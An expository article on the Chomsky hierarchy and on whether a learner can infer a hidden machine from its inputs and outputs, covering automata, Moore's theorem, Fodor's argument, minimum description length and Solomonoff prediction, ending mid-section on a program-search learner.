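# The Chomsky hierarchy and learning from inputs and outputs alone

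## Formal languages, machines and the Chomsky hierarchy

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages into four nested classes, ordered by the kind of machine needed to recognize the strings in a language. Regular languages, the lowest class, need only a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Context-free languages also need a stack, context-sensitive languages need a tape about as long as the input, and recursively enumerable languages need the unlimited tape of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer. The hierarchy began in linguistics and soon became part of the theory of computation. In the study of learning, it makes precise the old question of whether someone who sees only a machine's inputs and outputs can work out which machine it is, and whether this gets harder as the machine's memory becomes less restricted.

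In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), the linguist Noam Chomsky compared three kinds of grammar and asked whether any of them could generate all the sentences of English and nothing else. His 1959 paper, *On certain formal properties of grammars*, treated grammars as mathematical objects in their own right and set out the four levels of the hierarchy in their usual form.

### Strings, languages and grammars

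An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as {0, 1} or {a, b}. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, including the empty string, written ε, which has no symbols. A formal language is any set of strings over one alphabet, whether or not the strings mean anything. The binary strings with an even number of 1s form a language, and so do the grammatical sentences of English, if each English word is treated as a symbol.

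Nobody can write out every string in an infinite language, so we need a finite device that produces them, such as a grammar. A grammar has terminal symbols, which are the symbols of the alphabet, and nonterminal symbols, which are placeholders that must be replaced before the string is finished. One nonterminal is the start symbol, and a finite list of rules specifies which pieces of a string may be replaced by which others. For example, a grammar with start symbol S and the rules S → aSb and S → ab can produce aaabbb through the derivation S → aSb → aaSbb → aaabbb. This grammar generates exactly the strings that have one or more a's followed by the same number of b's, a language written aⁿbⁿ.

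Not every language has a grammar. A grammar is a finite text, so in principle one could list all grammars, but there are too many languages over an alphabet to list. As Chomsky pointed out, any theory of grammar therefore leaves uncountably many languages without a description.

### Recognisers and transducers

A recogniser reads a string and either accepts or rejects it. It recognises a language if it accepts every string in the language and rejects all others. The simplest recogniser is the finite automaton. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott (1959) introduced it as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types a string and presses a button to mark its end, and a light shows "yes" or "no".

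A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that assigns exactly one next state to every pair of a state and a symbol. It starts in q₀, moves once for each input symbol, and accepts the input if it ends in a state in F.

A machine needs only two states, Even and Odd, to check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. Even is both the start state and the accepting state. A 1 switches the state, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. On the input 1011, the machine passes through Odd, Odd, Even and Odd, so it rejects the string. It would need no more memory for a string of a million symbols.

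A transducer reads a string and writes another string. It is a finite automaton (or one of the more powerful machines below) whose transitions also emit output symbols. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) built their experiments on transducers because training a network to recognise a language also requires examples of strings outside the language, and there is no general way to construct a sufficient finite set of these. A transduction task avoids this problem because each input has one correct output. In their formal version, the transducer writes nothing while it reads the input, then writes its answer while it reads blank symbols.

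For transducers, the level in the hierarchy describes the function from inputs to outputs, not the sets of input and output strings. For example, in the task of reversing a string of a's and b's, the possible inputs are all strings over {a, b}, which is a regular language, and so are the possible outputs. But the machine has to store the whole input and output it in reverse order, which takes a stack, so Delétang and colleagues class the task as context-free.

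### The four levels

The levels differ in how much they restrict the form of a grammar's rules. In the table, capital letters are nonterminals, lowercase letters are terminals, and Greek letters are strings that can contain both.

| Level | Form of the rules | Machine | Memory besides its states | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (type 3) | A → a, A → aB or A → ε | Finite automaton | None | Binary strings with an even number of 1s |
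| Context-free (type 2) | A → α | Pushdown automaton | Unlimited stack, only the top readable | aⁿbⁿ |
| Context-sensitive (type 1) | αAβ → αγβ, with γ not empty | Linear bounded automaton | Tape in proportion to the input | ww, any string followed by its copy |
| Recursively enumerable (type 0) | Any string with a nonterminal → any string | Turing machine | Unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

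In a regular grammar, the string being derived contains at most one nonterminal, always at its right-hand end. This nonterminal corresponds to the state of an automaton. The rules E → 0E, E → 1O, E → ε, O → 0O and O → 1E exactly match the two-state automaton for strings with an even number of 1s, where E stands for Even and O for Odd.

In a context-free grammar, a nonterminal can appear in the middle of a string, so the string can grow on both sides of it at once, as with the rule S → aSb. The corresponding machine puts a token on its stack for each a and removes one for each b. It accepts if the last b removes the last token, and it rejects if an a follows a b.

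A stack returns its contents last in, first out. That suits a string followed by its mirror image, where the most recent symbol is the first one to check. It does not suit a string followed by its copy, because the first symbol to check lies at the bottom of the stack, under everything else. A linear bounded automaton can go back and forth along its tape: it marks off the first symbol of the first half, travels to the second half, compares, returns for the next symbol, and never needs more room than the input takes up. (In 1956 Chomsky thought the copy language lay beyond phrase-structure grammars altogether. That was too pessimistic, since the rules in that paper could depend on context, and context-dependent rules do generate it.)

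At the top level, rules may also erase symbols, and the grammar becomes as powerful as any computer program. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (Dvořák, 2026), a doctoral thesis that states the theory of grammars in a form a computer can check, gives a grammar that multiplies using thirteen rewriting rules. It generates strings of a's, then b's, then c's, in which the number of c's is the number of a's times the number of b's. For example, it generates aabbbcccccc, which represents two times three. The rules are unrestricted, but the language sits a level lower, because a linear bounded automaton can check the product by crossing off c's. A language's level is that of the most restricted kind of grammar that generates it, so a single grammar gives only an upper bound.

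A language is recursively enumerable if some program answers "yes" after finitely many steps for every string in the language and never answers "yes" for a string outside it. For a string outside the language, the program may run forever instead of answering "no". For example, to recognise the Turing machines that halt (say, when started on a blank tape), a program can simulate the machine described in its input and accept if the simulation stops. If the machine runs forever, so does the simulation, and someone waiting for an answer never learns whether one will come.

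A language is decidable if some program halts on every string and correctly outputs whether the string is in the language. *Feynman Meets Turing* (Böck, Boche and Fitzek, 2026) places the decidable languages strictly between types 1 and 0, with no grammar type of their own. A language is decidable exactly when both it and its complement are recursively enumerable. The language of machines that halt is recursively enumerable but not decidable, so its complement, the language of machines that run forever, lies outside the hierarchy.

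### Why no finite automaton recognises aⁿbⁿ

Suppose a finite automaton with k states recognises aⁿbⁿ. It reads the strings a, aa, aaa and so on, up to k + 1 a's, starting afresh each time. There are k + 1 strings but only k states to end in, so two of the strings, with i and j a's where i ≠ j, must lead to the same state.

If i b's follow each of the two strings, aⁱ and aʲ, the machine reads the same symbols from that shared state and so ends in the same one. It must accept aⁱbⁱ, which is in the language, so it also accepts aʲbⁱ, which is not. This contradicts the assumption, and since k could be any number, adding states does not help.

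Rabin and Scott used the same reasoning on a similar language, the strings 0ⁿ10ⁿ. They also presented a simplified form of a theorem by Anil Nerode, which extends the argument to measure exactly how much memory a language requires. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if, for every continuation, either both completed strings belong to the language or neither does. The smallest finite automaton for the language has one state for each group of equivalent beginnings, and if there are infinitely many groups, no finite automaton exists. The language of strings with an even number of 1s has two groups, while aⁿbⁿ has infinitely many, because each number of a's requires a different number of b's and so forms its own group.

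Chomsky used this kind of limit to argue that English is not a finite-state language. Sentences of the form "if S₁, then S₂" and "either S₃, or S₄" can be nested inside one another to any depth. Each "if" needs a matching "then", and each "either" a matching "or", in mirror-image order. A finite-state grammar needs at least 2ᵐ states to handle mirror-image strings with m symbols in each half, so no finite number of states is enough for every length. Phrase-structure grammars can handle this nesting, but Chomsky judged them too clumsy for the whole of English and added a third model, with transformations that turn one sentence into another (active into passive, for instance).

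### Deterministic context-free and counter languages

The four levels are too coarse for some of the experiments on neural networks, and two further classes fill the gaps.

The first arises from nondeterminism. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible moves at a step, and it accepts a string if at least one sequence of choices ends in acceptance. Nondeterminism doesn't let finite automata recognize any more languages. Rabin and Scott proved that a deterministic automaton can recognize the same language by tracking the set of all states the nondeterministic one could be in.

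Nondeterminism does make pushdown automata more powerful. For example, to recognise binary palindromes, which read the same in both directions, the machine should fill its stack during the first half of the string and empty it during the second, but nothing in the string shows where the middle is. A nondeterministic machine can guess the middle, but no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise this language. If a special marker is placed in the middle of each string, a deterministic machine can recognise the resulting language. The deterministic context-free languages are those that a pushdown automaton can recognise without guessing, and they include aⁿbⁿ.

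Counter languages belong to finite automata with one or more counters, which the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. A counter amounts to a stack with only one kind of token: its height carries information and its contents do not. The version that Delétang and colleagues use works in real time, one step per input symbol. (Without that restriction, two counters can imitate a Turing machine.)

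All regular languages are counter languages, and all counter languages are context-sensitive, but some counter languages are not context-free and some context-free languages are not counter languages. One counter is enough to recognize aⁿbⁿ, and two are enough for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no pushdown automaton can recognize. But a pushdown automaton can easily recognize a binary string followed by a marker and its mirror image, and a real-time counter machine cannot. The number of configurations that a real-time machine with c counters can reach after n symbols grows only about as fast as nᶜ, while there are 2ⁿ possible first halves. For long enough strings, two first halves must therefore lead to the same configuration, and the argument of the previous section applies again.

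### Infinite languages and finite samples

Every finite language is regular, which Rabin and Scott derived as a corollary. An automaton can recognise a finite list of strings using a branching tree of states with one path for each string. It accepts at the ends of the listed strings and sends everything else to a rejecting state. The automaton may be large, because it needs more states than the language's longest string has symbols. If an automaton with r states accepts a string of r or more symbols, it must pass through some state twice, and the symbols read between the two visits can be repeated any number of times, so the automaton accepts infinitely many strings.

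Only an infinite language can be above the regular level of the hierarchy. The strings aⁿbⁿ with n up to a million form a regular language, but no finite automaton can recognize the full set, with no limit on n. Any finite collection of strings has a regular explanation, even if the strings come from a context-free language that isn't regular.

A physical computer also has finitely many states, though perhaps an astronomical number, so it is strictly speaking a finite automaton. Rabin and Scott thought this made the finite automaton a more realistic model than the Turing machine, since nobody can say beforehand how much tape a Turing machine will need. The argument for the richer models is that they allow shorter descriptions. Chomsky considered limiting the length of English sentences, which would make a finite-state grammar possible, but objected that such a grammar would be "so complex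 as to be of little use or interest". For example, two grammar rules describe aⁿbⁿ for every n, while a finite automaton for just the first million cases needs a separate state for each count.

### Memory, not time or difficulty

All the machines in the hierarchy have the same finite control, as Delétang and colleagues stress, and differ in the memory attached to it. The hierarchy ranks them by how that memory is organised and how far it may grow with the input, not by running time. For example, the copy language ww is context-sensitive, but an ordinary program can check it with one comparison for each symbol of the first half. Some other context-sensitive languages are PSPACE-complete, which means that recognising them is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the length of the input.

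A language at a low level of the hierarchy can still be hard to learn. A set of a million randomly chosen binary strings of length 100 is finite, and therefore regular, but it has no pattern, so a learner could hardly get it right without seeing nearly every string. The language aⁿbⁿ is one level higher, yet most people guess the rule after three or four examples.

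## Learning as the inference of a hidden machine

Someone who sees ab, aabb and aaabbb and guesses the rule has inferred a machine from a few of the strings it accepts. Many theories of learning similarly treat the thing to be learned as a black box, a machine whose inputs and outputs a learner can observe but whose inner workings are hidden, and ask what the learner can find out about it. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* calls this task deciphering, which means finding out which member of a known set of automata the box is.

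### Four choices that define the problem

Whether a learner can succeed depends on which machines it considers, what data it gets, what counts as success, and whether it is trying to infer the machine's behaviour or the mechanism that produces it.

A learner's hypothesis class is the set of languages or machines it chooses from. The general definition in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (2025) leaves this set open, so it could contain all finite automata or all Turing machines. A neural network's hypothesis class contains every function that some setting of its weights produces. A learner can never arrive at a machine outside its class, however much data it gets. For example, the algorithm in *Sequential learning of automata from input–output behaviour* (Luneau, Richetin and Cayla, 1983) builds a finite machine step by step and separates states when it discovers contradictory sequences.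 An algorithm of this kind would keep adding states forever if it had to learn aⁿbⁿ from longer and longer strings, because it cannot add a stack.

A learner may receive its data passively or choose its own inputs. A passive learner might receive a text, which presents all the strings in the language and no others, or an informant, which presents all strings over the alphabet and labels each as in or out of the language. A learner that chooses its inputs is closer to an experimenter, and may fix them all beforehand or pick each symbol based on earlier outputs. It also matters whether the learner gets one run or several. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, several runs usually require either several copies of the machine or a way to reset it. Without a reset, one wrong input may put the machine in a state it can never leave, and the learner then cannot observe the rest of its behaviour.

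Data can also differ in how much of each run the learner sees. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an example with three states, s, p and q, and a light that is on only in q. If an observer types aab and watches the light throughout, the outputs are 0011 from s, 0100 from p and 1000 from q, so the observer can identify the starting state from a single run. An observer who sees only the last output can't tell p from q, since both runs end in 0. This handicap disappears over all possible inputs, because every intermediate output is also the last output of some shorter input. A trace records the intermediate steps of the computation itself and can include information that no collection of outputs contains. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* shows that traces can help with computable functions for which inputs and outputs alone are not enough.

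Under a strict standard of success, the learner must identify the right machine with certainty after finitely many observations. Identification in the limit is a weaker standard. It allows the learner to revise its guess finitely many times before settling permanently on a correct description, though the learner may never know that it has done so. A third standard requires only correct answers on most inputs.

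Checking a hypothesis against the hidden machine gets harder for more powerful machines, even when the hidden machine's full description is known. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott gave an algorithm that decides whether two finite automata accept the same strings. They also found that no algorithm can decide whether an automaton that moves back and forth over two tapes accepts at least one input.

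Finally, different mechanisms can behave identically. In an example from Calude and colleagues, one automaton has a single state with the light off, and another has two such states, neither of which ever leads to the other. No experiment can tell them apart. However, the smallest finite automaton with a given behaviour is unique except for the names of its states. Someone who knew the complete behaviour could therefore reconstruct that automaton, though the box might contain a larger one.

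A language's level in the hierarchy depends on which strings it contains, not on the machine used to recognize them. A learner that acquires a Turing machine for the strings with an even number of 1s has still learned a regular language, using a more powerful machine than the language requires. To get above the regular level, it has to learn to recognize a language that no finite automaton can recognize.

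### Moore's indistinguishable machines

In 1956 Edward F. Moore asked what experiments can establish about an unknown finite machine. His result, as restated in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012), is that for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have given the same outputs but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original. This is because the transitions an observer has worked out could be the complete table of a small machine or part of the table of a larger one. Observations can therefore establish a lower bound on the number of states, but not an upper bound.

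Suppose the box contains the two-state automaton that accepts strings with an even number of 1s, and an observer tests it on every string of up to three symbols. There are 15 of these, counting the empty string, and the box accepts 8 of them. It must have at least two states, since it accepts the empty string and rejects the string 1. The observer might conclude that it checks for an even number of 1s.

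But a different automaton, which accepts strings with either no 1s or exactly two, gives the same 15 answers. It needs four states, for no 1s so far, one, two, and more than two. The two machines agree on strings of up to three symbols because an even number of 1s in such a string can only be zero or two. They first disagree on 1111, which the two-state machine accepts and the four-state machine rejects. Testing 1111 rules out this rival, but a machine that accepts zero, two or four 1s still fits, and it first gives a wrong answer on a string with six. However many strings the observer tests, another such machine will fit all the answers.

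If the observer knows beforehand that the box has at most three states, the 15 answers are enough to determine how it responds to every string. Any three-state candidate and the two-state machine have five states between them. Before anyone presses a key, these states fall into two groups, those with the light on and those with it off. Inputs one symbol longer either split at least one group or split none, and if they split none, even longer inputs won't split any either. Five states in two groups allow at most three more splits, so three symbols are enough to separate any two states that can be separated. A candidate that agrees with the two-state machine on all 15 strings therefore agrees with it on every string.

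The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a general bound: if a machine has r distinct states, an experiment with r − 1 symbols can tell any two of them apart. In the example, one symbol fewer is enough because the observer can read the light before pressing a key. Each extra symbol doubles the number of binary strings, so trying every string up to such a length soon takes a great many trials, though a learner that chooses its questions well needs far fewer. Without a limit on the number of states, no algorithm can decipher every machine, at least among automata whose outputs belong to their transitions, but the Encyclopedia adds that a large part of them can be deciphered.

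Moore's theorem does not rule out good guesses. Fields, who applies it to observations in physics, stresses that scientists can still build models from what they have observed and design new experiments to test them. But they can't treat a model as complete just because it fits all the observations so far.

### Two arguments that learning cannot reach a higher level

Moore's theorem covers only finite automata. If observation cannot identify even a finite automaton, it may seem hopeless to infer a stack or an unlimited tape from observation. Two arguments make this doubt precise. Both are reconstructions, not any particular author's wording.

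The finite-record argument runs as follows:

1. To learn from inputs and outputs is to infer a machine from a finite record of them.
2. For every finite record, some finite automaton reproduces it.
3. The record therefore gives no ground for choosing a machine of a higher type.
4. A learner acquires only what its record gives it ground to choose, so it never acquires a machine of a higher type.

The learner's-type argument assumes that the learner is itself a machine of some type, such as a finite automaton. Whatever the learner acquires must become part of its own operation, and a machine can't contain a more powerful machine. So a learner can never acquire a machine of a higher type than its own, whatever data it receives.

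The closest published argument to the learner's-type argument is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's. In Rule and Piantadosi's reconstruction (*The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, 2025), Fodor's 1975 version assumes that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it. A learner can test a hypothesis only if it can already express it, and in that case it already has the means to express the concept. Learning can therefore never increase what a learner can express. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no program makes the language able to express something it could not express before.

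### A finite device that writes a Turing machine's program

In the argument about the learner's type, "hold a machine" could mean describing the machine or running it. We need to distinguish the type of the learning procedure, the type of the machine it describes, and the type of the device that runs that machine.

Suppose a device with a small fixed memory and a printer receives a text of a hidden language, which is either aⁿbⁿ or aⁿb²ⁿ. The device waits for the shortest string, which is ab in the first language and abb in the second. If it sees ab, it prints a program for a Turing machine that crosses off an a, goes right to cross off a b, returns to the next a and repeats, accepting if the a's and b's run out together. If it sees abb, it prints a version that crosses off two b's each time.

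Every text of the language contains its shortest string, so the device always prints the right program eventually. It needs only a few states, even though neither language is regular. A program is finite, so storing or printing it takes only finite memory, however much tape the program uses when it runs. A finite learning procedure can therefore find a correct description of a machine of a higher type.

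Now suppose the device also has to run the program. If it has a pencil and as much paper as it needs, it can keep its place in the program and use the paper as the tape, reading and writing one square at a time. The device and paper together then work as a Turing machine. Rule and Piantadosi note that the Turing machine began as a model of a human "computer", a mathematician working with pencil and paper. The finite device can be very simple, since some universal Turing machines, which can run any other Turing machine's program, have fewer than two dozen rules.

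Without the paper, the device has to keep the tape in its own memory. With room for 100 squares, it can handle aⁿbⁿ up to n = 50. The pigeonhole argument for finite automata shows that no fixed memory is enough for every n, however it is used. The learning procedure and the printed program are unchanged, but the device running the program is now a finite automaton. The learner's-type argument correctly limits what this device can run by itself, but it is wrong to apply the same limit to what the device can learn to describe.

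The types can also differ in the other direction. An algorithm like that of Luneau and colleagues can run on a general-purpose computer and still describe only finite machines.

Some researchers study the learner itself as a type of machine. In *Learners Based on Transducers*, Jain, Kuek and colleagues (2018) consider learners that carry a string of memory from one example to the next, with a finite transducer computing each update. In one case, the hidden language contains all binary strings that do not end in a certain word. The learner stores a guess at this word and moves to the next word whenever an example ends in its guess. It stops changing its guess once it reaches the right word.

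Jain and colleagues also prove a more general result about families of languages in which a finite automaton can check whether a string belongs to the language with a given index. If any learner can learn such a family from text, a learner with finite-state updates can do so too, though its memory may have to grow exponentially with the length of the longest example. The memory string does the work that paper does for the device above. (The languages in these families are all regular, so the result concerns the power of the learner and not a climb up the hierarchy.)

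### What remains of Fodor's argument

The distinction does not undermine Fodor's argument, which is about what a learner can express, and that depends on the hypothesis class. The device above could print programs for two context-free languages only because both were in its hypothesis class from the start. *Fodor on concepts* (2013) sums up the core of the argument as "no induction without a hypothesis space" and regards it as beyond dispute. It seems hard to deny, but it leaves open how rich the space is, and a learner with a small memory may have a space that includes Turing machines.

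Rule and Piantadosi build their reply on this. A Turing-universal system can already express every possible computation, so it has no expressive power left to gain. They argue that human minds are such systems, partly because people can learn to use Turing-universal formalisms and reason about them. If that is right, learning only has to pick out a machine that the person could already describe, rather than raise the person to a higher level of the hierarchy. This reply grants Fodor's main premise and requires the top of the hierarchy to be available before learning begins. It doesn't help a learner that can only describe finite automata.

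Such a learner would need its hypothesis class to change in some other way. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) proposes that more powerful structures can emerge through self-organisation, without the recombination of existing parts that Fodor had in mind. Fodor could accept this as a way of acquiring concepts and still deny that it is learning, because he thinks learning requires evidence that supports what the learner comes to believe.

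Turing had raised a similar puzzle in 1950. The rules of a learning machine should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, so it is hard to see how they could change. Turing answered that learning changes only more modest rules, which are valid for a time. In a modern computer, the processor's rules stay fixed while the program in memory changes, and the machine learns the program.

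### The objection that every physical device is finite

One might object that this has no practical importance because every physical machine, including the brain, is finite, so nobody has ever acquired or run anything above the regular level. Rabin and Scott preferred the finite automaton as a model of real computers. They also doubted that it was useful to be able to compute every computable function, since very few of these functions come up in practice.

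The objection is literally true, but a description that ignores the limit can still explain and predict what a finite device does. Suppose a program checks aⁿbⁿ with a 32-bit counter, adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b. The counter goes up to 4,294,967,295 and then returns to zero. Described as a finite automaton, the program has more than four billion states, but it can also be described as a counter machine with a rule of a few lines, which correctly predicts its answers on every string too short to overflow the counter. Combined with the counter's size, the rule also predicts the program's mistakes, such as accepting 4,294,967,297 a's followed by a single b. Switching to a 64-bit counter makes the finite automaton vastly larger but leaves the rule unchanged.

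This defence does not work for every device. A machine that stores a list of the correct strings up to n = 50 will fail at n = 51, and extra memory does not help unless someone also extends the list. The idealised description is useful when a device fails because it runs out of memory and would continue correctly with more. Engineers can check this by adding memory or by looking inside the device. Someone who sees only the outputs faces Moore's problem again, because a long enough list passes any given finite test.

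Fodor's argument also leaves out what learning can do for a mind with limited memory. Fodor regarded such limits as theoretically uninteresting, but Rule and Piantadosi point out that real people have them. They imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it cannot express a concept that takes six. If it first forms two groups of three and names each group, it can learn to express the concept by combining the two names. The mind is still a finite device, and the names take up memory too, so it can do more within its limits but does not move to a higher level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

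### The premises still open in the finite-record argument

None of this answers the finite-record argument, which is about evidence, not how the learner is built. The first premise is true of what a learner has seen at any given moment, though the learner may correct its earlier guesses as more data arrive. The second premise is also true, since a large enough table reproduces any finite record.

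The third premise, that a record gives no grounds for inferring a higher type of machine if a finite automaton fits it, is more doubtful. Machines of every type fit the same record, and in Moore's example a four-state machine fits the 15 answers as well as the two-state one does. If a record gave no grounds for choosing a machine whenever another also fitted, nobody could learn from examples even to recognise an even number of 1s. An argument against the higher levels therefore needs a reason to prefer finite automata other than their fit to the data.

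The fourth premise is also open. A learner's choice depends on its hypothesis class and its inductive bias, which makes it prefer some hypotheses to others that fit equally well. The learner might settle on a correct machine of a higher type without a record that rules out the finite alternatives.

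## Why finite data fit machines of every type, and how a learner chooses

The third premise of the finite-record argument is that if a finite automaton fits a record, the record gives no reason to choose a higher type of machine. Whether this is true depends on how a learner chooses among machines that fit equally well. Delétang and colleagues give the example of 2, 4, 6, 8, which can be continued in infinitely many ways, so any rule for picking one continuation needs assumptions that don't come from the data. A well-developed proposal is to prefer whatever gives the shortest description of the data.

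### One hundred strings

Suppose a learner has seen aⁿbⁿ for every n from 1 to 100 and nothing else. The smallest finite automaton that accepts exactly these strings needs 101 states to track the number of a's so far, from 0 to 100. Once the b's begin, it needs another 100 to track the number of b's still to come, from 99 down to 0. That makes 201 states, plus a rejecting state for everything else. For strings up to aᴺbᴺ, the automaton needs 2N + 1 states plus the rejecting state, while the grammar S → aSb | ab has two rules whatever N is.

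Both fit the record, and so do many other machines. A finite automaton with two states, plus a rejecting state, accepts any number of a's followed by at least one b. A linear bounded automaton could accept aⁿbⁿ unless n is a prime number above 100. If the next string is a¹⁰¹b¹⁰¹, it rules out the 201-state automaton and the linear bounded automaton, but an automaton with 203 states fits the longer record.

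### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns the preference for short descriptions into a calculation. As Grünwald (2004) explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, so the learner should choose the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to write down the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number it takes to write down the data with the hypothesis's help. A very loose hypothesis is short but leaves most of the data to spell out. A very exact one saves bits on the data but may itself be long.

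To get numbers, we need an encoding. A simple one writes an automaton as a table, with one bit per state for whether it accepts and, for each of the two symbols, the number of the next state. With 201 states and a rejecting state, each of these numbers takes 8 bits, so the table takes 201 × 17 = 3,417 bits. The two-state automaton takes 10. The grammar is a row of seven signs, "aSb|ab.", from a set of five, at 3 bits each, or 21 bits. (This leaves out the bits that state how many states an automaton has, which would make the automata slightly longer.)

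Encoding the data takes one bit each time the machine or grammar allows two ways to continue. The string aⁿbⁿ takes n bits with either the grammar or the exact automaton, except that the longest string takes one bit less with the automaton, which allows no further a. With the two-state automaton, the string takes 2n + 1 bits because the description has to give the number of b's separately.

| N (each string up to aᴺbᴺ seen once) | Automaton for exactly these strings | Automaton for any a's, then at least one b | Grammar S → aSb \| ab |
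|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 22 |
| 2 | 37 | 18 | 24 |
| 3 | 54 | 25 | 27 |
| 4 | 90 | 34 | 31 |
| 10 | 285 | 130 | 76 |
| 100 | 8,466 | 10,210 | 5,071 |

The loose automaton gives the shortest total for up to three strings. From N = 4 on, the grammar's total is shorter.

The same calculation can also favour the finite machine. Suppose the learner keeps receiving a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰ but never a longer string. Each appearance takes 100 bits to encode with the grammar and 99 with the exact 201-state automaton. After 3,397 appearances, the automaton gives the shorter total, and the learner should conclude that the language stops at a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰.

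### How the encoding moves the crossover

The crossover at N = 4 depends on the encoding. If the description must also include a definition of context-free grammars, and that definition takes 100 bits, the grammar overtakes both automata only at N = 14. If the definition takes 1,000 bits, the crossover moves to N = 44. A fixed number of extra bits delays the crossover but can't prevent it, because the grammar saves more bits as N grows.

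A cleverer encoding shortens the finite machine's description more. The 201-state automaton is very repetitive, and a richer description language could specify it as "the strings of this grammar, up to n = 100". That takes the grammar's 21 bits plus about 13 for the number 100, so the finite language's description is only about 13 bits longer than the infinite one's. But a learner that uses this description already has the unlimited rule and adds a cap to it.

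Grünwald considers this freedom a problem because the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another, which puts the procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". One response is to use a very general code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that universal two-part codes exist, and that the shortest totals under any two of them differ by at most a constant. However, a constant of 1,000 bits is enough to move the crossover from 4 to 44.

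Another response is to avoid encoding the hypothesis at all. In the prequential code, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, a sender and a receiver share a learning method. The sender encodes each new item using the predictions of a learner trained on the earlier items, and the receiver retrains the same learner after decoding each one. Nobody transmits the machine, and a learner that predicts well gives a short code. (Description length can also serve as a training objective for neural networks, and Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, found that networks trained this way generalise better from less data.)

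### Solomonoff prediction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses every possible program at once. Imagine a universal machine that takes coin flips as its program. A particular program p with l(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−l(p)), so each extra bit halves its chances. The probability that the output begins with a binary sequence x is then

λ(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs that make the machine print x first, without counting longer versions of the same program. After seeing x, the predictor gives the next symbol 0 the probability λ(x0)/λ(x). Programs that contradict the data drop out, and among the rest the short ones count most.

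Solomonoff proved a bound on this predictor's total error, which Chater and Vitányi (2007) set out in *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*. Suppose the data come from some computable probability distribution μ, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. Let sⱼ be the expected squared difference between the predictor's probability and the true probability that symbol j is 0. Then, over an infinite sequence,

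Σ sⱼ ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The proof starts from one way the machine could print x. The first coin flips spell out the shortest program for μ, with probability 2^(−K(μ)), and the later flips make that program print x, with probability μ(x). So λ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x). A code based on λ therefore uses at most K(μ) more bits than a code based on the true distribution μ, however long the sequence is. The expected number of extra bits is the sum of the expected extra bits at each symbol, and the squared error at each symbol is at most ln 2 / 2 times the expected extra bits there.

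If the shortest program for μ has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347, so the predictor is wrong by 0.5 or more on at most about 1,400 symbols on average, out of infinitely many. The bound depends on the length of the program, not on the language's level in the Chomsky hierarchy. A short program for a context-sensitive language gives a tighter bound than a long program for a regular one.

### Why no computer can run the predictor

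No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a simple version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any computable predictor, we can build a computable sequence that it fails to learn. At each step, we run the predictor on the sequence so far and add the symbol to which it gives the lower probability, or either symbol if the two are equally likely. The predictor therefore never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is computable and we only need to run it to find each next symbol.

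A real program can search for short descriptions for a limited time and use the best it has found. With more time, its estimates of λ(x) only rise towards the true value. The predictions are ratios of these estimates, and Sterkenburg shows that they eventually converge, but a later prediction may be further from the true value than an earlier one. Putnam's argument also applies to any computable approximation, which therefore loses the guarantee that made the original attractive.

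### Language from positive examples

Chater and Vitányi used Solomonoff's theorem to answer a well-known worry about how children learn language. Children hear sentences but rarely get useful corrections, so it seems that a child who adopts too permissive a grammar will never find out, because everything the child hears also fits that grammar.

Chater and Vitányi model speech as the output of a Turing machine that is fed random bits and cannot erase what it has written. The learner predicts each next word using Solomonoff's method. At each point it gives some probability to words that the true grammar forbids, and Chater and Vitányi prove that the expected total of these probabilities, over an infinite corpus, is at most K(μ)/ln 2. Because this total is finite over infinitely many words, overgeneralisation must fade away. As with the missing strings above a¹⁰⁰b¹⁰⁰, this happens because probability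 given to sentences that never occur makes the code for actual sentences longer.

The theorem assumes error-free speech and unlimited data, and its learner performs a calculation that no computer can perform. Chater and Vitányi therefore don't claim that children learn this way. They show that positive examples from a computable distribution contain the information a learner needs, which refutes the claim that no learner could succeed with such examples.

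### A learner that searches for programs

Yang and Piantadosi (*One model for the learning of language*, 2022) built a working learner on similar principles. Its hypotheses are small programs made from about twenty basic operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first character, testing whether two strings are equal, flipping a weighted coin and calling a function, which can be the program itself. Longer programs get a lower prior probability P(H). The learner searches for programs with a high value of P(H) · P(D | H). This amounts to minimising description length, because −log₂ of the product is the sum of one term for the program and one for the data.

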